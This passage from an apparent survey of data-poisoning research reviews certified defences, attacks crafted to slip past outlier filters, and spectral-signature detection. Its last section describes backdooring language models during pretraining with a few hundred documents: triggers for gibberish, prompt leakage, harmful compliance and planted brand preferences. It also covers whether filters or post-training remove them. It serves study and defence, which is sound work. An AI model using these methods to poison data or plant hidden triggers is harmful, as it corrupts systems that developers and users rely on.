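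This guarantee requires no filter and no assumption about the clean distribution. It holds for neural networks as well as linear classifiers, as long as training on the same part of the data always produces the same classifier. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed. The guarantee also covers each prediction separately, so it can rule out a targeted attack, whereas the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues cover only average accuracy.

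The same reasoning covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. An image with a trigger is a test input like any other, so a few poisoned points can change only a few votes on it. The guarantee assumes that the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi measured how many added or deleted images their method could withstand. The last column of the table gives the attack size at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

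| Data set | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

With k classifiers, the certified attack size can never exceed k/2, so large guarantees require many classifiers. But each classifier then trains on fewer examples and makes more mistakes. On MNIST, the vote is still accurate with 3,000 classifiers trained on only 20 images each. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 classifiers lowers both the accuracy and the certified attack size. Even with 50, the vote is 70% accurate, far below the accuracy of a good network trained on all the images.

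Training the 1,200 MNIST classifiers takes about 6.6 hours on one graphics processor, and training the 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers takes about 75 minutes. Each prediction requires running all k classifiers.

The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The images can then be trusted, so every classifier can use features learned from the whole unlabelled set and needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and the certified attack size rose to 392 changed labels. On the digits 1 and 7 alone, a specialised version certified every correctly classified test image against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. The learned features presumably separate these two digits so well that each classifier needs very few labels.

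Later methods differ in how the classifiers share the data. Bagging trains each classifier on a random subset and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example across several classifiers, without randomness, to obtain larger certificates.

### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n corrupted points in a training set of size N. They assume an attacker who knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples.

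If 100 inputs are equally common and their labels are unrelated, a learner has to see an input to know its label, which takes on the order of 100 draws. In a training set of 10,000, each input appears about 100 times. An attacker who corrupts all the copies of one input can leave the learner with no information about its label. This takes about N/n corruptions, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of draws the learner needs.

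Wang and colleagues prove the limit for this kind of problem and for the opposite extreme, in which the learner can already tell which inputs belong together and only has to match each group to a label. With k groups, a learner needs about k examples, and corrupting about 1/k of the training data is enough to defeat any defence.

If the conjecture is true, voting is as good as any defence, up to a constant factor. A defender can split N examples into N/n parts of n examples each and train a classifier on each part. Most of the classifiers will then be right, so the correct label leads by a fixed share of the N/n votes. A stronger defence would require base classifiers that need less data.

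Wang and colleagues trained the base classifiers on both the original images and copies changed by an existing set of alterations. The classifiers then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on traffic signs. The ensemble could therefore include more classifiers without losing accuracy, which roughly doubled the tolerated attack size on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs. Voting did about as well as nearest-neighbour classifiers once both used the same image features, although nearest-neighbour classifiers had earlier appeared better when a low accuracy was acceptable.

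However, the conjecture appears to set the limit too low when two distributions are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues support it by showing that telling two distributions apart takes at least about 1/Δ examples, where Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. An attacker who changes a share Δ of the data can make the two distributions identical. But telling apart two Gaussians with close means takes about 1/Δ² examples, far more than 1/Δ.

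A defence based on a robust estimate can do much better than voting at telling apart the two Gaussians from the section on displacement, whose means are 0.078 apart. A learner needs about n = 1,100 clean draws to identify the source of the data with 90% reliability, so with N = 100,000, N/n is about 90. Yet the median of those 100,000 draws would still be closer to the right mean if 1,000 of them were corrupted. The corrupted draws would move the median by about 0.013, and the halfway point between the means is 0.039 away. The advantage over voting grows as the means get closer. The conjecture is a more plausible guide when each answer depends on a few decisive examples.

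The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. Suya and colleagues note that it also applies to indiscriminate attacks if one averages the tolerance over all test inputs, or takes the lowest tolerance as the worst case.

### Certifying an ordinary training run

Voting requires a defender to replace one model with many. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, November 2025) instead bounds the effect poisoned data can have on an unmodified training run. The method works for neural networks trained by gradient descent and covers adversaries who alter, remove or replace up to a fixed number of examples.

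The version of the method that needs the least computation keeps, for each weight, a range containing every value the weight could have reached under any permitted change to the data. At each training step, it works out how high and how low each example's gradient could be, given the current ranges and the changes the attacker can make, and widens the ranges to match. When training ends, it certifies a prediction if every combination of weights within the final ranges produces that prediction. This typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training.

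The ranges are often too wide. For each weight, the method assumes that the attacker picks the examples that do the most damage to that weight, although no single choice of examples could be the worst for all weights at once. The excess also builds up during training. Suppose each example contributes a gradient between −1 and 1 to some weight, a batch contains 100 examples, the step size is 0.1, and the attacker may replace one example in each batch. The weight's range then grows by 0.002 per step and is 2 wide after 1,000 steps. The computed range actually grows faster than this, because wider ranges also allow more extreme gradients.

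For this reason, Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The ranges are especially loose for multi-class cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers with more than two classes. The possible weights can be described more precisely, but this requires solving optimisation problems during training. All versions assume fixed initial weights, example order and training settings, so a certificate applies to one particular run.

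In February 2026, the same group replaced loose bounds with exact ones for very small problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every gradient step and every test prediction as a single optimisation problem. Some of the problem's variables are whole numbers, such as the yes-or-no choice of whether to corrupt a given example. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the upper bound, the worst case is known exactly. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

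The experiments used linear models with 80 to 320 training points and a limit of one hour per problem. On Halfmoons, a synthetic set of 100 points in two classes, the solver could prove the worst case only for attacks that flipped at most 5 labels. The difficulty rises steeply with the number of flips because there are 75 million ways to choose 5 labels out of 100 and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10.

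Earlier methods that track ranges certified an accuracy of 0% in all these experiments, which is no guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small data sets, where one corrupted point is a large share of the data. The comparison therefore favours the exact method and does not show that the older certificates are equally weak on larger data sets. For now, the practical use of the exact method is to show what optimal attacks look like and where faster methods lose precision.

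### Counting the labels an attacker must flip

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, November 2025) considers an attacker who can only flip training labels and wants one particular test point classified a certain way. It defines the test point's *robustness* as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the attacker's answer on that point. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no method is likely to compute it efficiently for every data set.

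Gupta and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, find the exact minimum for each and add the results. This is valid because any classifier that fits the whole altered data set also fits each part. For the upper bound, they train a classifier on the original data plus a very large number of copies of the test point with the attacker's label. If the classifier gives the desired answer, the number of original labels it gets wrong is the upper bound. The averages for some of their 15 data sets lie far apart:

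| Data set | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 against 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| SST, sentences with language-model features | 6,920 | 0 | 1,142 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers against shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
| Emo, texts with language-model features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The lower bound is often zero because the parts are small. When a part has fewer points than features, some linear classifier can usually fit any labels, so the minimum for that part is zero. Splitting SST into 20 parts, for example, would leave 346 points in each part, and each point has 768 features. Larger parts would give better bounds but take much longer to solve. For the census data, the lower bound was zero for most test points but above 500 for 5% of them, so it can be informative for individual test points. On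 average, the upper bound took under two minutes per test point to compute, and the lower bound took under four.

The upper bound can also differ from the number of flips an attacker needs, because it shows only that a suitable linear classifier exists, and the victim's training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the share of test points that received the attacker's intended label ranged from 17% on the digits to 100% on a set of tweets. The bound also counts labels that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. These may make up much of the average upper bound on a data set of loans, which is 3,548 out of 11,200 labels.

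The low values are more worrying. In one case, flipping two digit labels was enough to make some linear classifier misclassify a 0 as a 4. A distance filter that ignores labels would not detect such flips, because the images are genuine.

### Distance from real attacks, and scale

The certified bounds are closest to the error caused by real attacks when the model is linear. The exact method leaves no gap between the bound and the worst attack when its solver finishes, but it has finished only on data sets of up to a few hundred points. When the filter used the true class centres, the certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues was within 3 percentage points of the error that attacks caused on 13,007 digit images, but the gap was large for text.

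Voting certificates for neural networks are so cautious that they are hard to compare with attacks. On MNIST, 3,000 classifiers reach 93% accuracy on clean data, but the certificate guarantees only 50% when 509 images (0.85% of the data) are added or deleted. Read as a limit on an indiscriminate attack, the certificate allows an amplification of about 51.

A real attack is unlikely to come near this figure. The guarantee assumes that one corrupted image can control the vote of the classifier trained on its part of the data, which contains about 1,000 images when CIFAR-10 is split among 50 classifiers. It also assumes that the attacker can choose a new set of corrupted images for every test image, whereas an actual attack on overall accuracy has to use one set for all of them.

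The networks behind these voting results are also small by current standards. Each learned from at most about 1,000 labelled images, because the method divides the labels among its classifiers.

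## Experiments on classifiers trained behind outlier filters

An experiment with a real attack gives a lower bound on the harm possible in that setting, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound. Researchers build the attack, run the filter, train the classifier and measure its error. If the attack fails, a better one may still exist. Several filters seemed strong in such experiments until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

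### Attacks that ignore the filter

Early poisoning attacks took only the learner into account. The attacker moved each poisoned point step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, limited only by the allowed range of each feature. With a linear classifier, this search tends to push points outwards, because a point's effect on the weights grows with its distance from the origin. Many points therefore end up at the edge of the allowed range, far from any genuine example.

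Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, showed that such points are easy to remove. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and on 200 emails to recognise spam. Their filter measured the distance from each new point to its fifth-nearest neighbour in a separate, trusted sample of the same class. It rejected the point if that distance was larger than for 99% of the trusted points.

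| Poison fraction | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter | Spam, no filter | Spam, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 6.2% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 21.0% | 7.0% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 39.1% | 7.0% | 19.5% | 11.4% |

The filtered spam classifier has the same error at every poisoning level, so the filter presumably caught every poisoned email. In the digits experiment, poisoning still did some harm, but at 20% poison the filter cut the amplification from 1.8 to 0.2.

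A much cruder attack, flipping labels at random, did more harm than the optimised attack when a filter was in place. When Paudice and colleagues added emails with randomly flipped labels to the training data for a spam task, 20% poison raised the error to 18.0% without a filter, slightly less than with the optimised attack. With a similar filter, which used the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted emails, the error was 14.9% with the flipped labels but only 11.6% with the optimised attack. An email with a flipped label is still a real email, so on average it lies closer to the class it is labelled as than an optimised point does.

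The defender had two advantages in these tests. The attacker did not account for the filter, and the defender used the trusted sample to fix the feasible set in advance, so poisoned points could not shift it.

### Attacks built to pass five filters

Koh and colleagues removed both advantages in the same year. They attacked a support vector machine protected by the five filters listed in the opening section, each computed from the poisoned data and set to discard 5% of every class. The attacker could add at most 3% poison and knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender would choose, so the poisoned points had to pass all five. They ran each filter separately and judged an attack by the filter that did best against it.

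| Data set | Training examples | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (two digits) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change | near 0 |
| MNIST (ten digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% | 2.1 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% | 2.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% | 5.8 |
| Enron (emails) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% | 6.9 |

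On Enron, 3% poison is only 124 emails. Smaller amounts did more harm per poisoned email. One attack raised the error to 13% with 1% poison and to 21% with 3%, so its amplification (the increase in error divided by the fraction of poison) fell from about 10 to about 6.

The table combines results from different attacks. The influence attack, used for the two-digit and Dogfish rows, refines the older step-by-step search and moves each poisoned point back into the feasible set whenever it leaves it. This attack was too slow for IMDB. The other two attacks start from a *decoy*, a classifier that does badly on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well. They then search for feasible points that would move training towards the decoy. One of them took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, while the influence attack took almost five hours.

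All the errors in the table are lower bounds on the worst case. Suya and colleagues later reached 28.8% error on Enron with the sphere and slab filters in place, also using 3% poison.

On MNIST-1-7, the influence attack added only 7.5 percentage points of error even when Koh and colleagues raised the amount of poison to 30%. Steinhardt and colleagues had already added 39 points on the same digits with the same amount of poison, using an attack designed to rotate the slab filter. Judging the filters by the influence attack alone would underestimate the harm by a factor of about five. The influence attack's failure at 3% poison is more informative, because the certificates computed in 2017 also indicate that no attack can do much harm at that level when the defender uses both filters.

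Separating two digits is also unusually easy. The same classifier family lost 6.2 points of accuracy when separating all ten, some of which look much more alike than a 1 and a 7.

### Why both kinds of filter failed

The neighbour, subspace and loss filters adapt closely to the data, so a tight cluster of poisoned points can pass all three. Removing exact duplicates would not prevent this, because near-copies also form a cluster.

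Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the corrupted points does not weaken an attack on a support vector machine or logistic regression if the feasible set is fixed and, for each class, *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under these conditions, an attacker can place all the corrupted points in each class at a single location and reproduce the effect of points spread over many locations.

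For the hinge loss, the reason is that a poisoned point with a margin below 1 pulls the weights by yx, while a point with a margin above 1 does not pull at all. Suppose the attacker has 60 points labelled as spam, all with margins below 1. Together they pull with 60 times their average position. Replacing them with 60 copies of that average leaves the total pull unchanged, because the average also has a margin below 1. The average is also inside the feasible set, because the set is convex.

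The sphere and slab filters are harder to distort because they depend on the class centres, which 3% poison cannot move far once the sphere has limited the distance of each point. But their limits are simple to write as constraints, so the attacker can search for the most harmful points that satisfy them. With thousands of word features, a sphere that admits 95% of the emails in a class still leaves a lot of room for such points.

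The poison barely moves the centres, so the attacker hardly needs to anticipate how it will change these filters. Koh and colleagues tried an attack that repeatedly recalculated the feasible set as the poison changed. At 3% poison, the recalculation increased the error on Enron by only a few percentage points.

The attack needed both to cluster its points and to keep them within the distance limits. An older version of the influence attack, which stayed within the limits but did not cluster its points and lacked some other improvements, never raised the Enron error above 10%. The filters were useful against attackers who had not planned for them, which agrees with the findings of Paudice and colleagues.

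### What each filter contributed

The sphere filter was indispensable, since it limits how far out a poisoned point can lie.

The slab filter reduced the harm by a few percentage points on every data set. This reduction mattered most on the image tasks, where error was low to begin with. With 1% poison and no slab filter, the influence attack raised error to 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. The Dogfish figure was 5% when the attack also had to pass the slab filter.

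The main results in the table assume that every attack avoids all five filters, including the four that were not running at the time. An attacker who knew that the defender used only a sphere could ignore the slab's limits and do more damage. The table therefore does not show the worst case for a defender with one well-known filter.

The loss filter lowered the error on Enron by a few percentage points, partly because of rounding. The attack first finds fractional word counts and then randomly rounds them to whole numbers. A count of 0.01 occasionally becomes 1, and if the classifier gives that word a large weight, the poisoned email has a high loss.

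Koh and colleagues report that their attacks would have been just as effective without the neighbour and subspace filters.

### Poison with a low loss

A defender can train a model and then delete the examples it fits worst. This loss filter stops attacks that simply look for the points with the highest loss. An improved version of the 2017 attack reached only 10.0% error on Enron behind the filter. Its poisoned points contradicted the clean data so strongly that the trained model mostly failed to fit them, so the filter could detect them by their high loss.

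The decoy helps an attacker avoid both problems. The attacker uses only poisoned points that the decoy classifier would fit well. If training ends near the decoy, these points have a low loss under the trained model, and some clean examples have a high loss. With this restriction, the same basic attack reached 23.7% error on Enron.

The loss filter therefore relies on the first model being mostly right. If the poisoned points have already heavily skewed that model, deleting the points it fits badly may remove the clean examples that would have corrected it.

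### Why a stronger penalty can increase harm

Koh and colleagues found that strengthening a support vector machine's penalty on large weights generally increased its error on Enron when the attack targeted the sphere filter. This happened even though the penalty limits how much one example can change the model. They varied the defender's penalty strength, λ, from 0.009 to 0.9, while the attacker prepared for 0.09.

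An extreme case helps to explain the result. If λ is so large that no example can reach a margin of 1, every example pulls on the weights all the time. The best weights are then

θ = (average of yx over all training examples) / λ.

With a large penalty λ, the classifier's direction depends on a plain average, the estimate that coordinated poison shifts most easily. With a smaller λ, many clean examples have margins above 1 and do not affect the boundary. If poison moves the boundary and reduces those margins below 1, the same examples begin to counteract the poison. With a large λ, the clean examples cannot add this resistance because their influence is already at its maximum.

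Koh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a heavily restricted model has trouble fitting the poisoned and clean data at once. Their result also suggests that the attacks do not depend on overfitting, which a stronger penalty would normally reduce.

A very small penalty is not a reliable defence either. At λ = 0.009, the error caused by the influence attack fell below 10%, but one of the decoy attacks still caused 22% error. A stronger penalty could also make the loss filter more effective by producing a model that the attacker had not prepared for.

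### When the attacker gets the learner wrong

Koh and colleagues also tested attacks that assumed the wrong learner, by changing the defender's training after the attacker had chosen the poisoned points. In one test, the defender ran a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights a few examples at a time, instead of finding the exact minimum. In another, the defender replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss, a smooth alternative.

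The attacks remained effective against four of the five filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. Its score depends on the trained model, so if the attacker is slightly wrong about the training procedure, poisoned points can have a higher loss than expected. The other filters' scores depend only on the points' positions.

The 24% figure for Enron is therefore most reliable when the defender filters points by position and uses a known type of linear model. It is less reliable when the defender filters by loss and keeps the training procedure private, though an attacker can allow for this uncertainty by leaving a wider safety margin. The attacker knew the clean data in all of these tests.

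### Looking for poison inside a neural network

A linear classifier of this kind has a single best set of weights, which the attacker can compute, but a neural network does not. Koh and colleagues point out that an attack on a network might work with one random starting point and fail with another, and they left open whether their own attacks would raise a network's general error. Targeted attacks and backdoors partly avoid this difficulty by adding poison that resembles the inputs they are meant to affect, but they change few other predictions.

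A network also gives the defender another place to look. Its layers turn an image into a *representation*, a list of numbers that the final layer uses to choose a class. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the logic of the spectral filter to these representations:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the representations of its training images and subtract their average.
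3. Find the direction in which they vary most, and score each image by how far it lies along that direction.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores and train again.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker put a small coloured mark on images of one class, such as aeroplanes, and labelled them as another, such as birds. Ordinary images varied too much in their raw pixels for the method to find the marked ones, but the two groups separated in the representations of a late layer. The mark predicts the false label very well, so training tends to amplify it in the network's representations.

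Distance alone still could not separate the marked images from the unmarked ones, because the lengths of their representations overlapped substantially. Projecting the representations onto a random direction did not separate them either. The defender needed to project them onto the direction of greatest variance, as in the theorems on mean estimation.

The table shows the results when the poison made up 5% of the target class, or about 250 images. "Attack success" is the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class. The last column gives the same share for a network trained on clean data.

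| Target class | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after filtering | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four other attacks | 97.9% to 99.8% | 0 | 0.0% to 8.3% | 0.0% to 8.0% |

The filter removed nearly all of the harm, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%. It missed the most poison in the attacks with the least effective backdoors. This fits the explanation, because a network that has only partly learned the mark amplifies it less. Making an attack stronger may therefore make it easier to detect, although eight attacks with similar marks are weak evidence for a general rule.

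Tran and colleagues also made the clean data more varied by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets". The filter still caught every car image mislabeled as a pet.

Smaller attacks are harder for this method to find. By the variance formula in the section on displacement, 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones must lie about 4.7 standard deviations from the clean average to add as much variance as the clean images already have in that direction. With 25 poisoned images, the distance rises to about 14 standard deviations. A backdoor that works with few images could therefore add less variance than its class naturally has.

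Every attack in these tests predated the filter, so none was designed to evade it. Tran and colleagues called the signatures a barrier and said that an undetectable attack would have to prevent them from forming, but they did not prove that no attack could do this. A trigger can also resemble a natural feature, like the hats on cats in an earlier section, so unusual variation does not always indicate poisoning.

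### Most of the poison may be harmless

The number of corrupted images that a filter misses can be a misleading measure of the damage they do. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studies targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker changes training images very slightly, leaving their labels correct, to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. The attack works only if the altered images push the weights in nearly the same direction as a mislabelled copy of that test image would.

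Researchers started with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, and searched for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. When the victim trained a whole network from scratch, the attack needed only 40 of the images (8%). A filter could therefore remove the other 460 without stopping the attack, although removing those 40 would stop it. When the victim kept an existing network and trained only its last layer, the attack needed about 90% of the images, because the attacker had far fewer weights to influence and could prepare most of the images successfully.

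The 40 harmful images did not have the highest loss or the lowest-confidence predictions, so deleting examples by either measure removed many clean images and left much of the harmful poison. This agrees with the results on linear classifiers, but the explanation here is different because the poison starts as ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The harmful images did differ from the others in their gradients. Early in training, these moved away from the gradients of the image's own class and from one another. Yang and colleagues used this isolation as a filter. At intervals during training, they chose representative examples from each class, assigned each remaining example to the representative with the closest gradient, and dropped any representative that had no examples assigned to it. They report that this defeated several strong targeted attacks with only a slight loss of accuracy,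 and ran 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defence.

This is another neighbour test, and clusters defeated the neighbour test on linear classifiers. Yang and colleagues argue that clustering is difficult here because each altered image must stay close to a different original, so the gradients follow different paths towards the target. This argument relies on a limit on how much the attacker can alter each image. An attacker who submits entirely new images has no such limit and could try to give them similar gradients.

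### Attacks on a small group

In a *subpopulation attack*, the attacker targets a group of people or inputs instead of a single example.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, 500 of them from one group. If an attacker adds 250 mislabelled examples from that group, they make up only 0.5% of the training set, but the group now has one false label for every two correct ones. Even if the classifier then gets the entire group wrong, overall test error rises by at most one percentage point, so a defender who monitors only the average would probably miss it.

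A sphere filter offers little protection if the targeted group is an ordinary part of the data, because the added examples may have realistic features and only a wrong label. A small legitimate group can also lie far from its class centre, in which case a strict filter would delete its clean examples too. The harm to the group would look like poor performance on rare data, which is common even without an attack.

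### Recent tests of representation filters

Filters based on learned features are still in use, and some catch almost all of the poison in tests. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a defence for systems that recognise short spoken commands. The attacker adds a sound such as a clap or whistle to recordings, and the defender groups the recordings by features learned without labels. In most settings the filter removed more than 98% of the poison, and never more than 8% of the clean data.

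A few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack's success rate jump, so those high removal rates don't establish that the filter prevents harm. In one test, the filter removed 99% of the poisoned recordings and left 54. That implies about 5,400 at the start, so a 98% removal rate would leave about 108. By contrast, in the tests by Tran and colleagues, the 57 poisoned images that remained raised the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point over a clean network. Because the same number of missed examples can be nearly harmless for one learner and dangerous for another, a removal rate has to come with a measurement of their effect.

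The malware results from September 2026 are less favourable to filters. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies an attack that exploits disagreements between antivirus software and machine-learning detectors. The poisoned files are working programs that resemble normal ones in the features the detectors use. The researchers tested six defences, including spectral signatures, sphere and slab filtering, a loss filter and a voting method. The filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, the same share Koh and colleagues used eight years earlier.

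Some defences reduced the attack's success in particular cases, but none eliminated it consistently. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* attributes this to the fact that most of them assume poison produces unusual representations, unusual losses or a recognisable trigger pattern. The results do not show that every malware filter would fail, and the success rate of a targeted attack cannot be compared directly with the excess error on Enron.

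Defenders can also repair suspect examples instead of deleting them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes methods that use generative models to remove possible triggers from images and recover the harmless content. This could preserve data that a strict filter would throw away. *SAGE* (October 2026), a paper on cleaning data with the help of verified examples, describes over-filtering as a recurring problem for outlier methods.

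Verified examples would restore one of the advantages that Paudice and colleagues gave their defender, but they are hard to collect. In a test reported in *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poison that altered the inputs but left the labels correct. A defender who relies on such inspections could put poisoned examples into the trusted set and then treat them as normal in every later comparison.

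## Experiments on language model pretraining

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model reads billions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), mostly collected from the web, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model to act as an assistant, using a much smaller, more carefully curated set of conversations. Nobody can read all the pretraining text, so an outsider's documents are more likely to remain in it than in the post-training data.

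The usual measure of a language model's quality is *perplexity*, the exponential of its average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 1%.

### The same 250 documents at every scale

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each setting, 72 in total.

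The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure the attack's success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

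The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares of the training data:

| Model | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same poisoned text made up one in 14,000 training tokens at the smallest scale and one in 620,000 at the largest. An attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of the data would have had to write 43 times as much for the largest run as for the smallest.

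Diluting the corrupted examples with more clean text seems to matter little, at least over a fourfold range, since runs that trained the same model on half and double the data gave similar results. Results were also similar across model sizes, but larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled the dilution there.

Souly and colleagues then tested other factors with less compute by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. When a batch (the group of examples behind one update of the weights) contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that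 a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### Challenges to the constant count

Tests from 2026, all on fine-tuning rather than pretraining, support the constant count in some settings and contradict it in others. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The count therefore mattered more than the share, but it was several times higher than 250. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which the next section covers, found that the share mattered rather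 than the count.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which poisoned examples taught a model to answer a particular user in German. Adding clean examples could strengthen this behaviour. One model trained on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones showed it at most 4% of the time. When there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the behaviour again. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, this happened as the average number of poisoned examples per batch fell below one.

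That last result is hard to reconcile with pretraining, where 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a behaviour even though nearly every batch in a run that long must have contained none of them. The planted behaviours and the training methods differ, and nobody has yet isolated which difference explains the conflicting results. The 250 is therefore best read as a measurement for one simple behaviour.

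### Whether a filter would catch the documents

Souly and colleagues asked how many documents an attacker needs, and did not test whether a filter would remove them. A simple filter probably would have caught most of the gibberish. After a short opening of ordinary text, each document continued with hundreds of tokens drawn at random from a very large vocabulary. No model can predict random tokens, so these documents would have an extremely high perplexity, and a developer who discards text above some perplexity threshold would probably discard them. (Removing duplicates would not help, because the random text differs from one document to the next.)

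The German documents are harder to filter, since text that changes language can be fluent both before and after the change. Souly and colleagues don't give the minimum number of poisoned documents needed for that attack at full pretraining scale, so their main result covers only the poison that is easiest to filter.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, consider filters for four kinds of poison. They think perplexity filters may detect gibberish and toxicity filters might detect some examples of compliance with harmful requests. They expect poison written in ordinary English, such as false comparisons between products, to pass most filters. They did not run any filters to test these judgements.

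### Poison that survives later training

A backdoor in a pretrained model matters less if post-training removes it. Souly and colleagues list whether post-training would remove theirs as an open question. In their Pythia experiments, the backdoor slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and draw no general conclusion.

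Zhang and colleagues had already tested persistence on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each read 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then went through two standard kinds of post-training: fine-tuning on good answers, and training on preferences between pairs of answers. They tried four attacks:

- *Gibberish after a trigger* persisted, in up to 100% of responses. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as well as clean ones.
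- *Repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger* persisted. On models with more than 1 billion parameters it leaked more than a hand-written request to a clean model did.
- *False beliefs*, such as a preference for one brand of printer, persisted and needed no trigger.
- *Obeying harmful requests after a trigger* did not measurably persist. The trigger still changed the model's output, which often became incoherent.

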